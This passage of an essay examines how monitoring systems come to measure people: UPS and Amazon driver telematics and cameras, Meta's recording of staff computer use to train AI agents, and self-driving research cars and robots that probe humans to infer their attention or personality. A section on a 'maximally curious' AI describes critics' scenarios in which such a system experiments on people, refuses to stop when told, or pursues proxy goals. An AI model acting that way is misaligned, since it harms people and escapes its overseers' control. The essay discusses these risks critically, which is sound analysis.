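Much of the benefit to UPS came from drivers changing how they drove in response to being monitored. Earle said the company told drivers every day if they were reversing too much. In a system meant only to predict, this kind of reaction is a nuisance, as with the households that used less electricity because they knew researchers were studying them.

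The seat-belt figures show how much the two aims can differ. When drivers wore their belts 98% of the time, the entropy of whether a driver was wearing one was 0.14 bits, so a reading could provide little information on average. After the programme raised belt use to 99.8%, the entropy was 0.02 bits, and maximising information gain would have given even less reason to keep the sensor. UPS still had a good reason to keep it, because drivers might have returned to their old habits without it.

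Controlling drivers also tends to require more detailed records than predicting what they will do. A van's past fuel bills may be enough to predict that its usual driver will use a lot of fuel next week. To correct the driver, a supervisor needs to know whether the cause is idling or hard acceleration, and who was driving, so that the right person gets the instruction. Mistakes about individuals also matter more. One wrong entry about a parked postal van would barely affect a forecast for the whole fleet, but it could lead to a disciplinary hearing for a letter carrier.

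Boodlal and Chiang designed their ten-month trial around this distinction. Telematics monitored every truck, but only the drivers in the pilot groups received feedback, coaching and rewards. In the pilot group of long-haul drivers, the less severe unsafe events, such as sudden braking, fell by 55% and the more severe ones by 60%. Fuel economy improved by 5.4% for these drivers and by 9.3% for the pilot group in trucks without a sleeping compartment, although that group drove 27% more of its distance at high engine speed. Because the drivers received all three measures together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

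### Cameras in the cab

Sensors on a van can record hard braking, but not whether the driver was looking at a phone. Amazon began putting cameras in its branded US delivery vans in 2020 and expected nearly all of the vans to have them by April 2023. Royle (2023) describes four lenses that cover the driver, the road and the sides of the van. The cameras record "100% of the time" and flag 16 kinds of safety violation. In the opinion article *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, Rosenblum (2026) reports that the cameras, made by Netradyne, are still in use.

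Amazon's van drivers work for contractors, and what the cameras in the vans detect affects the contractor's score with Amazon. Some drivers have covered the lenses with stickers, according to Business Insider. Royle quotes a driver who complained about having to pull over to take a sip of coffee.

The UPS contract bans driver-facing cameras but permits driver-facing sensors that sound an alert when the driver seems distracted. Supervisors may use these sensors for coaching only during a new driver's training or 30-day qualifying period. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) argues that such a sensor is a camera, because its manufacturer, Lytx, describes a product that analyses images of the driver. According to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, Lytx has confirmed that the devices in UPS vans record no video or audio. Both could be right, since a device can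 analyse an image without recording it.

Who receives the result matters more to drivers. An alert that only the driver hears can correct a lapse without giving a manager anything to use later. Teamsters for a Democratic Union had assured members that the sensors would provide no data to management. It now reports that managers in some areas are calling experienced drivers into the office over the alerts, which suggests that some information is reaching management.

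### Crashes, pay and stress

Most of the evidence that cameras prevent crashes comes from companies that sell or use them. Amazon's pilot covered more than two million miles between April and October 2020, and the company reported 48% fewer accidents in a statement included in *Amazon ditching plans to monitor delivery drivers for mask wearing*. Amazon gave Business Insider the same figure after more than half of its US fleet had cameras, and later reported a 35% fall in accident rates across its network. Amazon didn't describe a comparison group in any of these statements, and traffic in 2020 was far from normal.

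Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* describes an analysis of 2,600 fleets by the camera maker Samsara. Crashes fell by 73% over 30 months in fleets that combined cameras facing the road and the driver with alerts and coaching. According to Trucknews' *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*, this was more than twice the fall in fleets with only road-facing cameras. Watching the driver may well prevent some crashes, but fleets that choose to do it may also take safety more seriously in other ways.

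Smaller claims have similar problems. In Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*, one haulier reports 15% fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Weather or luck could explain the difference. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* describes a before-and-after study of driver-facing cameras by ATRI, a trucking research institute. The study was still recruiting fleets in June 2026.

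Studies of feedback to drivers are more informative. Researchers at UC San Diego compared commercial drivers who were alerted before highway work zones with a control group who were not, using more than 228,000 vehicle visits to 4,080 work zones. The alerted drivers slowed down significantly more. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested written reports based on telematics. Among 30 British drivers, the rate of risky events fell by 47% while they received the reports, and was 65% below its original level in the three weeks afterwards. Among 54 Nigerian drivers, it fell by 19%. Neither test had a parallel control group, but the British result suggests that drivers can keep up better habits for at least a few weeks after the reports stop.

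The effect of monitoring on pay is harder to isolate. *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, by Schneider, Weil and Su, compares delivery companies using a 2025 survey of nearly 10,000 workers. Harvard Kennedy School gives average pay of $19 an hour for Amazon's drivers, $25 at FedEx and $35 at UPS. UPS has monitored its drivers closely for years and still pays the most, so monitoring doesn't by itself keep wages low. UPS drivers have a union contract, while Amazon uses contractors, and the survey doesn't separate the effect of cameras from the effects of differences like these. The evidence on stress comes mainly from drivers. Earle said the sensors felt "like big brother" and that a driver who took the daily criticism personally would get too frustrated to want to do the job.

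### Does the drift argument explain the vans?

The argument is right that drivers become worth measuring once a company understands its vans and routes, but it is wrong about the order and the motive at UPS. UPS logged drivers' days before it had sensors in the vans, and then measured engines and drivers with the same equipment. It judged the results in minutes, gallons and accidents. If UPS had been unable to coach drivers, discipline them or redesign their job, it might still have wanted stop times to plan its routes, but it would have had little use for the seat-belt records.

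The share of lost productivity attributed to drivers also depends on which behaviour a company measures. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) estimates that one kind of misconduct, fake remarks about parcels, lowers productivity at a delivery company by 1.6%. A loss of that size is worth addressing in a company that handles 1.5 million parcels a day, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement through better maps and routes.

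Amazon's next sensor, a pair of camera glasses for drivers, is meant to collect data for those maps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* that Amazon wants 5,000 drivers to be wearing the glasses by the end of 2026 and more than 20,000 a year later. The glasses guide drivers to the right package and drop-off point. They also take a picture every few seconds while the driver is on foot, and the pictures feed an AI system that maps neighbourhoods. Amazon filmed its drivers for six years before using them to measure paths and doorsteps, which reverses the order in the drift argument. Amazon says that it never intended surveillance and that it blurs people and number plates before staff review the images, but customers can't opt out of having their homes photographed.

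## Recording office workers' computer use to train AI

Amazon's camera glasses collect pictures for an AI system while drivers do their usual rounds. In April 2026, Meta began collecting AI training data from its own office staff in much the same way. It installed software on US employees' work computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, based on internal memos seen by Reuters.

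Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. According to one memo, the company's models still had trouble with tasks people find easy, such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. The software ran on a list of work apps and websites. eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* names four: Gmail, Google's chat service, an internal tool called Metamate, and VSCode, which most engineers use to write code.

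### What one more recording teaches

AI companies have already trained their models on most of the easily available text, so another web page mostly repeats what a model has learned. Recordings of people at work are much scarcer. An accountant might publish a finished spreadsheet, but hardly anyone publishes the clicks that produced it. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, as saying in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data" available, so companies had to work out how to produce it.

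Active learning follows the same reasoning, and also takes account of what earlier examples have covered. Suppose a company's staff file expenses in ten programs, and an agent has to learn which of two equally likely menus to open in each. It starts with 10 bits of uncertainty, and the first recording from each program removes 1 bit, so ten recordings, one from each program, would remove all 10 bits. If 95% of claims go through one program and the other nine share the rest equally, a hundred recordings taken at random would provide only 4.8 bits on average, because about 95 of them would show the same menu.

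Meta seems to have run into this problem. On 30 April its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that the company was feeding "a very large amount of content" into the model, according to Common Dreams (2026). By late June the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, thought the programme had gathered too much of the same thing. In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he says variety matters far more than volume, because many similar recordings in effect count as one example.

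An active learner would have estimated how informative the recordings would be before requesting them. Meta instead installed recording software on most of its US employees' computers, and no published account describes an algorithm choosing whom or what to record. If Meta later trained its models on only the most informative recordings, it would save computing time but would not protect the employees, because the software would already have recorded them.

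One of Bosworth's plans is closer to active learning. In an April memo, he imagined agents doing most of the work while employees directed and reviewed it. The agents would learn from the moments when employees felt the need to step in. An agent would probably learn more from a correction than from another recording of routine work, because the correction shows it a case it got wrong. Employees would choose the examples, but they would do so in response to the agent's mistakes.

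Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) notes that Meta hasn't explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them. Without that information, nobody outside the company can say how much the recordings were worth.

### From launch to suspension

At first employees could not opt out, and when one asked about it, Bosworth replied that there was no opt-out on a work laptop. Others asked how the software, which covered Gmail, would avoid recording their health or financial information, and he suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. Platformer points out that privacy laws and worker protections in Europe prevented Meta from using the software on staff there.

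Employees posted flyers in at least five US offices on 12 May, according to Bansal's *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (2026). The flyers called the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign a petition. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* argues that the software would inevitably record social security numbers and health information. It also complains that Meta let executives opt out and showed staff no completed privacy review, although Bosworth had told employees the project had passed one. The petition cites California privacy law, which gives employees the right to know what data a company holds about them and to request its deletion.

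Many employees also feared that they were training their replacements. On 20 May, eight days after the flyers appeared, Meta began laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions. heise online's *After protests* reports that employees could apply if they handled sensitive content, had slow home internet or had limited access to power. Meta also said it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed. Bosworth later said Meta had added the wider opt-outs a couple of weeks after the launch because it needed variety. But The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* puts the change two months after the launch, when more than 1,500 people had signed the petition. The protests probably influenced the change at least as much as the need for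 variety did.

Meta soon had to stop the whole programme. According to Outlook Business, Meta discovered on 18 June that any employee could open the databases of recordings, and its first fix failed. The following Monday, an engineer issued an internal notice that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been exposed. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the tables included private conversations and performance data. One employee also mentioned personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026).

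Meta suspended the programme that day, saying it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth admitted that the company hadn't met the standards in its own privacy review. He later blamed a researcher who had put processed data in the wrong place, and said that no outsider had broken in.

In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if it returned. By then more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Press accounts also describe flyers and a UK union drive, but no lawsuit. Privacy lawyers had warned that the software might collect European employees' data despite their exclusion, presumably when their messages appeared on an American colleague's screen.

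### Software that watches workers for their managers

Most office monitoring software is meant to supervise people, much like the sensors in delivery vans. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in August 2026, described how thousands of employers use such tools to track where their workers are and how quickly they finish tasks. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, said her employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she spent so long with each patient. Many of those patients had several chronic conditions or needed an interpreter, which the recorded times alone wouldn't show.

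Training an agent to use a menu, unlike supervising an employee, doesn't require knowing who clicked on it. Meta could therefore have removed employees' names from the recording files without losing much of their value for training. But names also appear in emails and documents on the screen, so this would not have made the recordings anonymous.

Recordings made to train AI could also be used to track employees' performance. A manager with access to them could see how long an employee spent on each task, much as UPS managers could with their printouts. Zuckerberg told staff that nobody was watching them and that Meta wasn't using the data to track performance. No evidence has emerged that he was wrong, but employees had to rely on the company's rules and access controls, and the access controls failed within about two months.

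The companies that sell monitoring software may also pass the data on. Researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and the University of California, Berkeley, tested nine widely used products, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. They signed up as an employer, then logged in as a worker and recorded what the apps sent out. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) gives the results:

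| What the researchers found | Extent |
|---|---|
| Products that sent outside companies data identifying workers, such as names and email addresses | All 9 |
| Documented instances of this sharing | 121 |
| Outside web domains that received online activity data, such as IP addresses and browsing | 145 |
| Products able to track precise location in the background or outside working hours | 3 |
| Products that required access to a phone's motion sensors to clock in | 3 |

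The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. Some of the activity data went to the Russian search company Yandex. The test shows where the data went, but not what each recipient did with it. It covered nine products, so it can't show how common the practice is among smaller ones.

Sending a worker's email address to Facebook doesn't help an employer supervise that worker or learn more about them, so a company could buy the software for a narrow purpose and still expose its staff to unrelated data sharing. As far as anyone has reported, Meta's programme kept its recordings inside the company, but that offered limited protection in a company of 78,000 people.

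### Paying volunteers and building practice tasks

Meta could have paid people to make recordings. In June 2025 it had spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, Wang's former company, which built its business on collecting data about work from contractors. Zuckerberg argued that employees were better teachers because they were on average more intelligent than the people Meta could hire for such tasks. Meta's original justification, however, was that it needed to record people choosing from dropdown menus. Most contractors can do that well, so employees' intelligence is a weak reason to record them doing it, though it may be a good reason to learn coding from Meta's engineers.

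In *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026), Roytburg describes a different approach at OpenAI. According to January reports, the company was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, after removing anything confidential. Contractors can decide whether to take part, but their former employers and clients may not have agreed. Finished files also don't show the steps that Meta wanted to record.

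The number of volunteers Meta would need depends on whether it knows what its models are missing. In the expenses example, ten people would be enough if the company could find one willing user of each program. If it didn't know which tasks to look for, it would have to recruit more widely. With about 300 randomly chosen volunteers, it would have a 95% chance of including someone who does a task that 1% of staff do. For a task that one employee in a thousand does, it would need about 3,000 volunteers, still less than 4% of Meta's workforce before the layoffs. Real volunteers wouldn't be a random sample, and people who handle confidential work might be especially reluctant to take part. Meta could attract more of them by paying them, but it would still need consent from the customers and colleagues whose messages appear on their screens.

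Practice tasks avoid that problem. A company can build a copy of an expenses program, fill it with invented receipts, and ask people to file a claim. It can also let the agent try the menus itself and have software check whether the claim went through, without recording anyone. This seems well suited to learning dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, where the agent is mostly uncertain about the program rather than the person using it.

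Practice tasks work less well for learning what people do all day. Their designers can include only the situations they think of, and real office work is full of odd exceptions and half-finished requests. Bosworth made a similar case for recording employees. According to *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), an online summary of a podcast interview, he called the use of employee data "genius" because it captured "long-tail" behaviour, the many things people do only rarely. A company could use practice tasks for the basics and pay volunteers to record the exceptions, though Meta has published nothing showing how much performance it would lose by doing so.

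### Chosen for information, but not by an algorithm

Meta chose the recordings for what they would teach a model, so the pursuit of information explains this case better than it explains San Diego's cameras. AI companies also followed an order like the one in the drift argument, using up the easy text first and then looking for data that would add more. But that text was already a record of human behaviour, so Meta moved from what people had published to what they did at their desks, rather than from physical processes to people.

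Convenience also mattered. Meta already employed the people and owned the laptops, so its managers could order the recording without recruiting anyone. Consistent with the drift argument, they appear to have given little weight to the intrusion until the petition and the security failure put outside pressure on them.

In the expenses example, a system that maximised information gain would record one user of the popular program, ignore the rest, and then look for users of the other nine. If Meta had worked this way, it might have recorded far fewer people. But it would also have concentrated on people whose work was unusual, and unusual work is often easier to trace to a particular person. Employees with sensitive jobs could be among the most informative people to record, and a system that selected people only by information gain would not exempt them.

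## Cars and robots that test people to learn about them

Managers at Meta decided whom to record, but in some research on self-driving cars, software makes a similar choice from moment to moment. Its objective rewards it for learning about the people nearby.

This research starts from a premise much like one in the drift argument. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that sensors can accurately measure much of the physical state of traffic, but a car can only infer other drivers' intentions and aggressiveness from how they drive. They treat much of the uncertainty on the road as irreducible in practice, but uncertainty about drivers as reducible.

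In one simulation, a car had to make three lane changes in quick succession and knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle around it. A planner that inferred the other drivers' dispositions typically halved the rate of unsafe situations, or raised the success rate by 50%, compared with planners that treated differences between drivers as random noise. However, it sometimes only matched QMDP, a simpler method that also infers dispositions but never acts in order to learn about them. Some of the benefit therefore came from watching drivers closely, without testing them.

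### A car that edges into the next lane

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that tests drivers on purpose. It keeps a *belief* about a nearby driver, which here is the probability that the driver is attentive rather than distracted. Before each move, it simulates the next few moments with an attentive driver and with a distracted one. Both simulated drivers do whatever suits them best, but the distracted one puts less weight on avoiding a collision. The planner then chooses the actions with the highest expected value of

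H(belief now) − H(belief after the driver reacts) + λ × driving reward.

The first two terms are the information gain. The driving reward, weighted by λ, covers goals such as avoiding collisions. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance that the driver is attentive and a 50% chance that the driver is distracted, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, both types hold their speed and the planner gains no information. If the car edges toward the driver's lane, suppose 90% of attentive drivers brake but only 20% of distracted ones do. Braking would raise the probability that the driver is attentive to 82%, and not braking would lower it to 11%. The expected information gain is 0.40 bits, so the car edges over unless the driving reward it would lose, multiplied by λ, is more than 0.40.

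In simulation, the car edged into the next lane, braked in front of the driver behind it, and inched forward at an intersection, though nobody had programmed these particular moves. Without the information term, the same car kept its lane and speed or waited at the intersection, and it sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against both versions in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. On average, the software estimated a 66% probability that a driver was attentive when they were, and 34% when they were distracted. These averages combine both versions of the car, so they don't measure how much the probing helped. In a separate comparison, the probing car was significantly more accurate about both attentive and distracted drivers. The sample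 was too small and too young to show how drivers in general would react, especially on a real road, where a mistake could injure them.

The car also adjusted to drivers' reactions. When drivers were distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed up at the intersection to make room. Sadigh and colleagues attribute these adjustments to the trade-off between gathering information and staying safe.

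### Making people reveal more

A camera on an office ceiling mostly records what people would have done anyway. The probing car changes what a driver does so that the reaction will be informative. In symbols, it chooses its own action *a* to increase

I(driver's type; driver's reaction | a).

The car needs the probe because attentive and distracted drivers may behave alike on a quiet stretch of road, leaving even a better camera no difference to record. The probe changes drivers' behaviour in order to measure them. UPS also changed its drivers' behaviour by measuring it, but that change was the goal.

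*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes an automated car that tests the driver behind it to learn how fast that driver wants to go. The drivers were simulated with equations, and no people took part. The car travels at 20 metres per second, holding up a driver who would like to do 25. A version of the car that only observed the driver mistook this restricted speed for the preferred one, and after 50 seconds its best estimate was 19.86 metres per second. Another version spent every other five-second period choosing the actions that would most change its current belief, and its estimate reached 23.56.

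The car then used what it had learned. If a driver seemed to want to go faster than 23 metres per second, it braked in front of them so that they would move to the faster lane, and in the simulation the driver's speed rose by 20%. In a second scenario, where a lane was about to end, the car estimated how large a gap the driver needed to merge. It arrived at 48 metres by probing, compared with 109 by watching. With the smaller gap, the surrounding vehicles did 38% less braking and accelerating. In the first scenario, the car blocks a driver who hasn't asked for help and can't know why it is braking, although the researchers describe both manoeuvres as help and many drivers might agree.

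*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) combines learning about a driver and influencing them in a single merge. The planner starts with an uncertain belief about whether the driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and picks a manoeuvre that should minimise the entropy of that belief. The driver's first response makes "aggressive" look more likely. The car keeps probing, the driver yields, and "cooperative" becomes the most likely type. This is good for the merge, but the measurement is ambiguous, since the driver may have been cooperative from the start or may have yielded because the car kept pushing. Sadigh and her co-authors had assumed that a driver's type stays fixed, but warned that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a robot probes them.

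### Safer merges and more near misses

The main safety argument for probing is that a car must act on a guess about other drivers, and a wrong guess can cause a crash. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) simulated a highway merge in front of an uncooperative vehicle. Two of the planners it tested were overconfident that the vehicle would yield, and they collided with it. The probing planner first tested whether the vehicle would cooperate, then completed the merge.

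Probing can also be dangerous. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) ran 200 simulations of each of several driving situations, using a model of human driving based on ten volunteers. They counted a near miss whenever two cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds. When the robot car had plenty of room or was moving slowly, probing saved time and caused near misses in fewer than 2% of runs. When it was close to the other car and moving fast, probing still saved time but caused many near misses. At an intersection, the near-miss rate exceeded the 35% that the researchers take as normal for daily traffic. The volunteers had also said they felt unsafe when the robot car changed lanes very close to them.

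To make the car safer, the researchers limited its reward for learning. One of them, acting as the expert, drove the robot car carefully while the software recorded the actions taken in each situation. The software then multiplied the learning bonus for each action by an estimate of the action's safety, based on how often the expert had taken it. An action the expert never took in a given situation earned only about 1% of the usual bonus. With this change, the car caused significantly fewer near misses but took longer to work out what the other driver intended. Chen and colleagues also treat information only as a means of completing the drive, so their car can ignore a driver who doesn't affect it. Their objective is therefore closer to value of information than Sadigh's is.

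Human drivers may well probe one another in the same way. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) modelled lane changes recorded on American highways. Their model includes an "inquiry" reward, the mutual information between how the other driver reacts and how large a gap that driver prefers to keep. In one case, a driver slowed down before moving over. A model without any communication rewards predicted that the driver would speed up and stay in lane. The full model correctly predicted the slowing, because it scored only slightly lower on self-interest (4.06 instead of 4.18) and nearly twice as high on inquiry (1.78 instead of 0.91). A driver can therefore probe by holding back rather than pushing in.

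For mandatory lane changes, the full model cut the error in predicted position three seconds ahead from 1.72 to 1.46 metres (14.7%). Without the inquiry reward, the error was 1.57 metres. The test scenes came from the same lane changes as the training scenes, so these figures don't show how well the model would predict a driver it had never seen. The average weight on inquiry was close to zero but varied considerably between drivers, with some driving as if seeking information about the other driver and others as if avoiding it.

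The form of the information reward also affected safety. Li and colleagues tried a version that rewarded the largest possible difference between the other driver's reactions, however improbable the types of driver who would produce it. This version predicted optional lane changes slightly better but led to a collision in one simulated case. The researchers suggest that it encouraged more aggressive probing because, unlike mutual information, it didn't weight each case by its probability.

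### Robots that approach strangers

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended Sadigh's idea from one driver to a crowd. Its robot estimates three personality traits (psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism) from the way each person walks around others. The robot also has to avoid collisions and explore the room, but its main goal is to learn the traits. Its objective adds up the expected information gain about everyone within range.

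When two simulated people, one familiar and one new, walked toward the robot, it turned toward the new one. Greedy selection would make the same choice, because the robot had little left to learn from the familiar person.

In simulations with 1 to 100 people, the probing robot's estimates had on average 29.2% less error and 79.9% less uncertainty than those of a robot that only watched. It achieved this by coming close to people far more often. With one person in a ring-shaped corridor, the probing robot had 2,029 close encounters and the watching robot had 82. Neither robot hit anyone. Probing helped much less in a crowd of 100, because people in a crowd already have to react to one another. The robot therefore gains most from probing people who would otherwise be undisturbed.

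The researchers also tested the method on 20 adults, who played a computer game in which they steered a dot through a crowd of other dots. The players signed consent forms, but the researchers didn't tell them that a robot might control one of the dots. The method's personality estimates correlated moderately (0.47) with the results of a standard questionnaire. It put 70% of players in the correct one of two broad classes, compared with 55% for always guessing the larger class. Afterwards, 16 of the 20 players said they hadn't experienced any unacceptable behaviour from the other dots.

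The same 20 people then watched videos of simulated crowds and judged the personalities of highlighted figures. They were right 81.5% of the time when the probing robot was in the crowd and 63.9% when the watching robot was. By making people react, a probing robot can reveal their traits to any onlooker.

Ji and colleagues hope the method could eventually help diagnose autism. They compared 7 autistic participants aged 9 to 20 with 8 others aged 10 to 16, using a similar game. The robot's estimates tended to be more extreme for the autistic group, perhaps because these players more often kept to one pattern of movement. But six of the seven autistic participants were male and six of the eight others were female, and the groups also differed widely in intelligence scores. The one non-autistic player with extreme estimates had a much lower intelligence score than the rest of that group. The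 study is too small to separate the effect of autism from these other differences.

The participants or their guardians had agreed to take part, but people walking past a robot in a public building haven't, and few of them would expect it to assess their personality. *A Service Robot in the Wild*, a 2024 field study, says that asking everyone who passed the robot for consent was logistically unfeasible, and that collecting fuller data from people without their knowledge would have been "a serious privacy breach". The researchers therefore collected no extensive data about individuals.

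Consent is even less practical on a road, where a probe may last a few seconds. A car can at least talk to the person inside it. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes automated vehicles that clarify a driver's request or explain a manoeuvre, then adapt to the response. Even then, the vehicle is "an active participant in shaping the human behavior it observes", so its readings depend partly on how it asks. Sadigh and her co-authors acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would accept being probed.

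Ji and his co-authors built a limit on contact into the game with autistic players. The weight on information gain fell as the robot spent time near the player, reached zero once contact passed a set threshold, and recovered slowly after the robot moved away. No autistic player had an emotional outburst. The researchers also suggest recording only the share of each personality type in a crowd and discarding the individual estimates. This would protect people from later misuse of the records, but the software would still have to assess individuals first, as with Transport for London's route counts.

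Of all the cases so far, these systems come closest to the mathematics of the drift argument, because most of them choose actions by their expected information gain. But they don't show a system drifting toward people, because the researchers chose people's attention, intentions or personality as the subject, and the software only worked out how to learn about it.

### A "maximally curious" AI

In 2023, soon after launching xAI, Elon Musk argued that a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would be good for people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes this as Musk's plan for making the company's systems safe. Musk preferred it to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. His claim is an optimistic version of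 the drift argument. In this version, a system that tries to understand everything turns to people without being told to, because it finds them especially informative, and protects them for that reason.

Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half. It could also lose interest in happy people, as scientists did after building colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. They then returned to less pleasant experiments. An AI might also decide that it could learn the same things with fewer resources by simulating people.

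His second objection was that nobody could reliably make such an AI anyway. Developers would train it by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. For example, he suggests the AI might value complexity and so prefer random noise to people, much as the entropy-seeking agents preferred static. He accepts that every AI company has this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to recover from a mistake. An AI trained to follow orders can be told to explore and later to stop, whereas one trained only to be curious has no reason to obey.

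In If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, make two objections to Musk's plan for a "truth-seeking" AI, a goal he had mentioned alongside curiosity. First, they argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't reliably make it value truth, because nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. Their example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Second, they think an extremely capable AI that did value truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is an inefficient use of resources for discovering truths.

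The argument over whether people would be safe assumes a system whose only goal is to gain information and that has enough power to pursue it. In Sadigh's formula, having no other goal means setting λ to zero. Her car would then back away from a distracted driver only if a crash would reduce the information it could gather.

On that assumption, the critics have the stronger argument. Information gain measures what a system can learn from people, not how they fare. It can favour experiments over observation, as when the car edged into the next lane. It also falls as the system learns, as when the robot turned from the familiar person to the stranger. Someone defending Musk could reply that people keep changing, but people in misery change too, and studying them would still have to yield more information than anything else the system could do with the same resources.

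Alexander allows that Musk may have meant curiosity to be only one part of a larger plan, and he doesn't object to an AI that has understanding the universe among its goals. People's safety would then depend mainly on the AI's other goals, such as avoiding harm or stopping when told to. Developers would still have to instill those goals reliably, a problem that Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares all say is unsolved.

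## What the cases share and where they differ

A "maximally curious" AI is hypothetical, but all six real cases ended with someone measuring people. The table compares them on the points that matter to the drift argument.

| Case | Target | Already well measured | Who chose to measure people | Stated reason | Could anyone direct the people measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua laboratory | Heating and cooling energy, comfort | Weather and the building, in simulation | Researchers | Past patterns can't predict irregular occupancy | Not by the controller |
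| London Underground | Passengers' routes and crowding | Trains, station entries and exits | TfL staff | Better travel information, at less cost than surveys | Partly, through signs and travel advice |
| San Diego streetlights | Traffic and parking, later crimes | Very little | City officials, later the police | City planning, later investigations | Suspects, by arrest |
| UPS vans | Time, fuel and accidents | Deliveries and breaks | Managers | Safety, fuel and maintenance | Yes, by supervisors |
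| Meta's recordings | AI agents' skill at computer tasks | Published text | Managers | Models struggled with menus and shortcuts | Yes, though Meta denied using the data for this |
| Test cars | Other drivers' attention and intentions | Vehicles' positions and speeds | Researchers chose the subject, software chose the probes | Wrong guesses about drivers cause crashes | Partly, by making them brake or yield |

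No system in the table compared measuring people with measuring physical things and then chose people. In London, at Meta and in the test cars, the target concerned people from the start. The laboratory and UPS targeted energy and cost, which people only influence, but UPS logged its drivers' days before it put sensors on its engines.

In each case, measuring people took little extra equipment. TfL already had Wi-Fi, Meta already owned the laptops, and San Diego got its cameras as part of a lighting deal. UPS bought new sensors, but the same system monitored both the engine and the driver.

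### Weather stations in Antarctica

Some systems follow the same selection rule without ever instrumenting people. Antarctica has few weather stations, and new ones are expensive. In *Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes*, Andersson, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to choose sites for ten more. The goal was to estimate how far each day's air temperature departed from the normal for that date across the whole continent.

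The network was trained on data from 1950 to 2013 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Given temperature readings from a few places, it estimates the temperature everywhere else. It also estimates the uncertainty at each place and how its errors in different places are related.

The software started with the locations of 79 real stations and divided Antarctica into 1,365 squares, each 100 kilometres across. For each square, it calculated how much uncertainty about the continent's temperatures would fall if a new station there reported the temperature the network predicted. It averaged this reduction over 105 dates, added the best square to the network's inputs, and repeated the process until it had chosen ten. This method is greedy selection by information gain. The researchers also tried two related scores, one that ignored the links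 between places and one that measured the fall in variance.

The researchers checked the choices by revealing ERA5's temperatures at the chosen squares for 2018 and 2019. From the fifth station onward, each score did much better on the kind of accuracy it targeted than a rule of thumb that puts new stations as far as possible from the old ones. The ten stations chosen by variance cut the typical error by 0.77°C. Across all the squares, a station's expected benefit correlated strongly with its actual benefit (0.90 to 0.93, depending on the score). However, this was a simulation with no instrument noise, and the researchers expect cost and safety to override many of the software's choices in practice.

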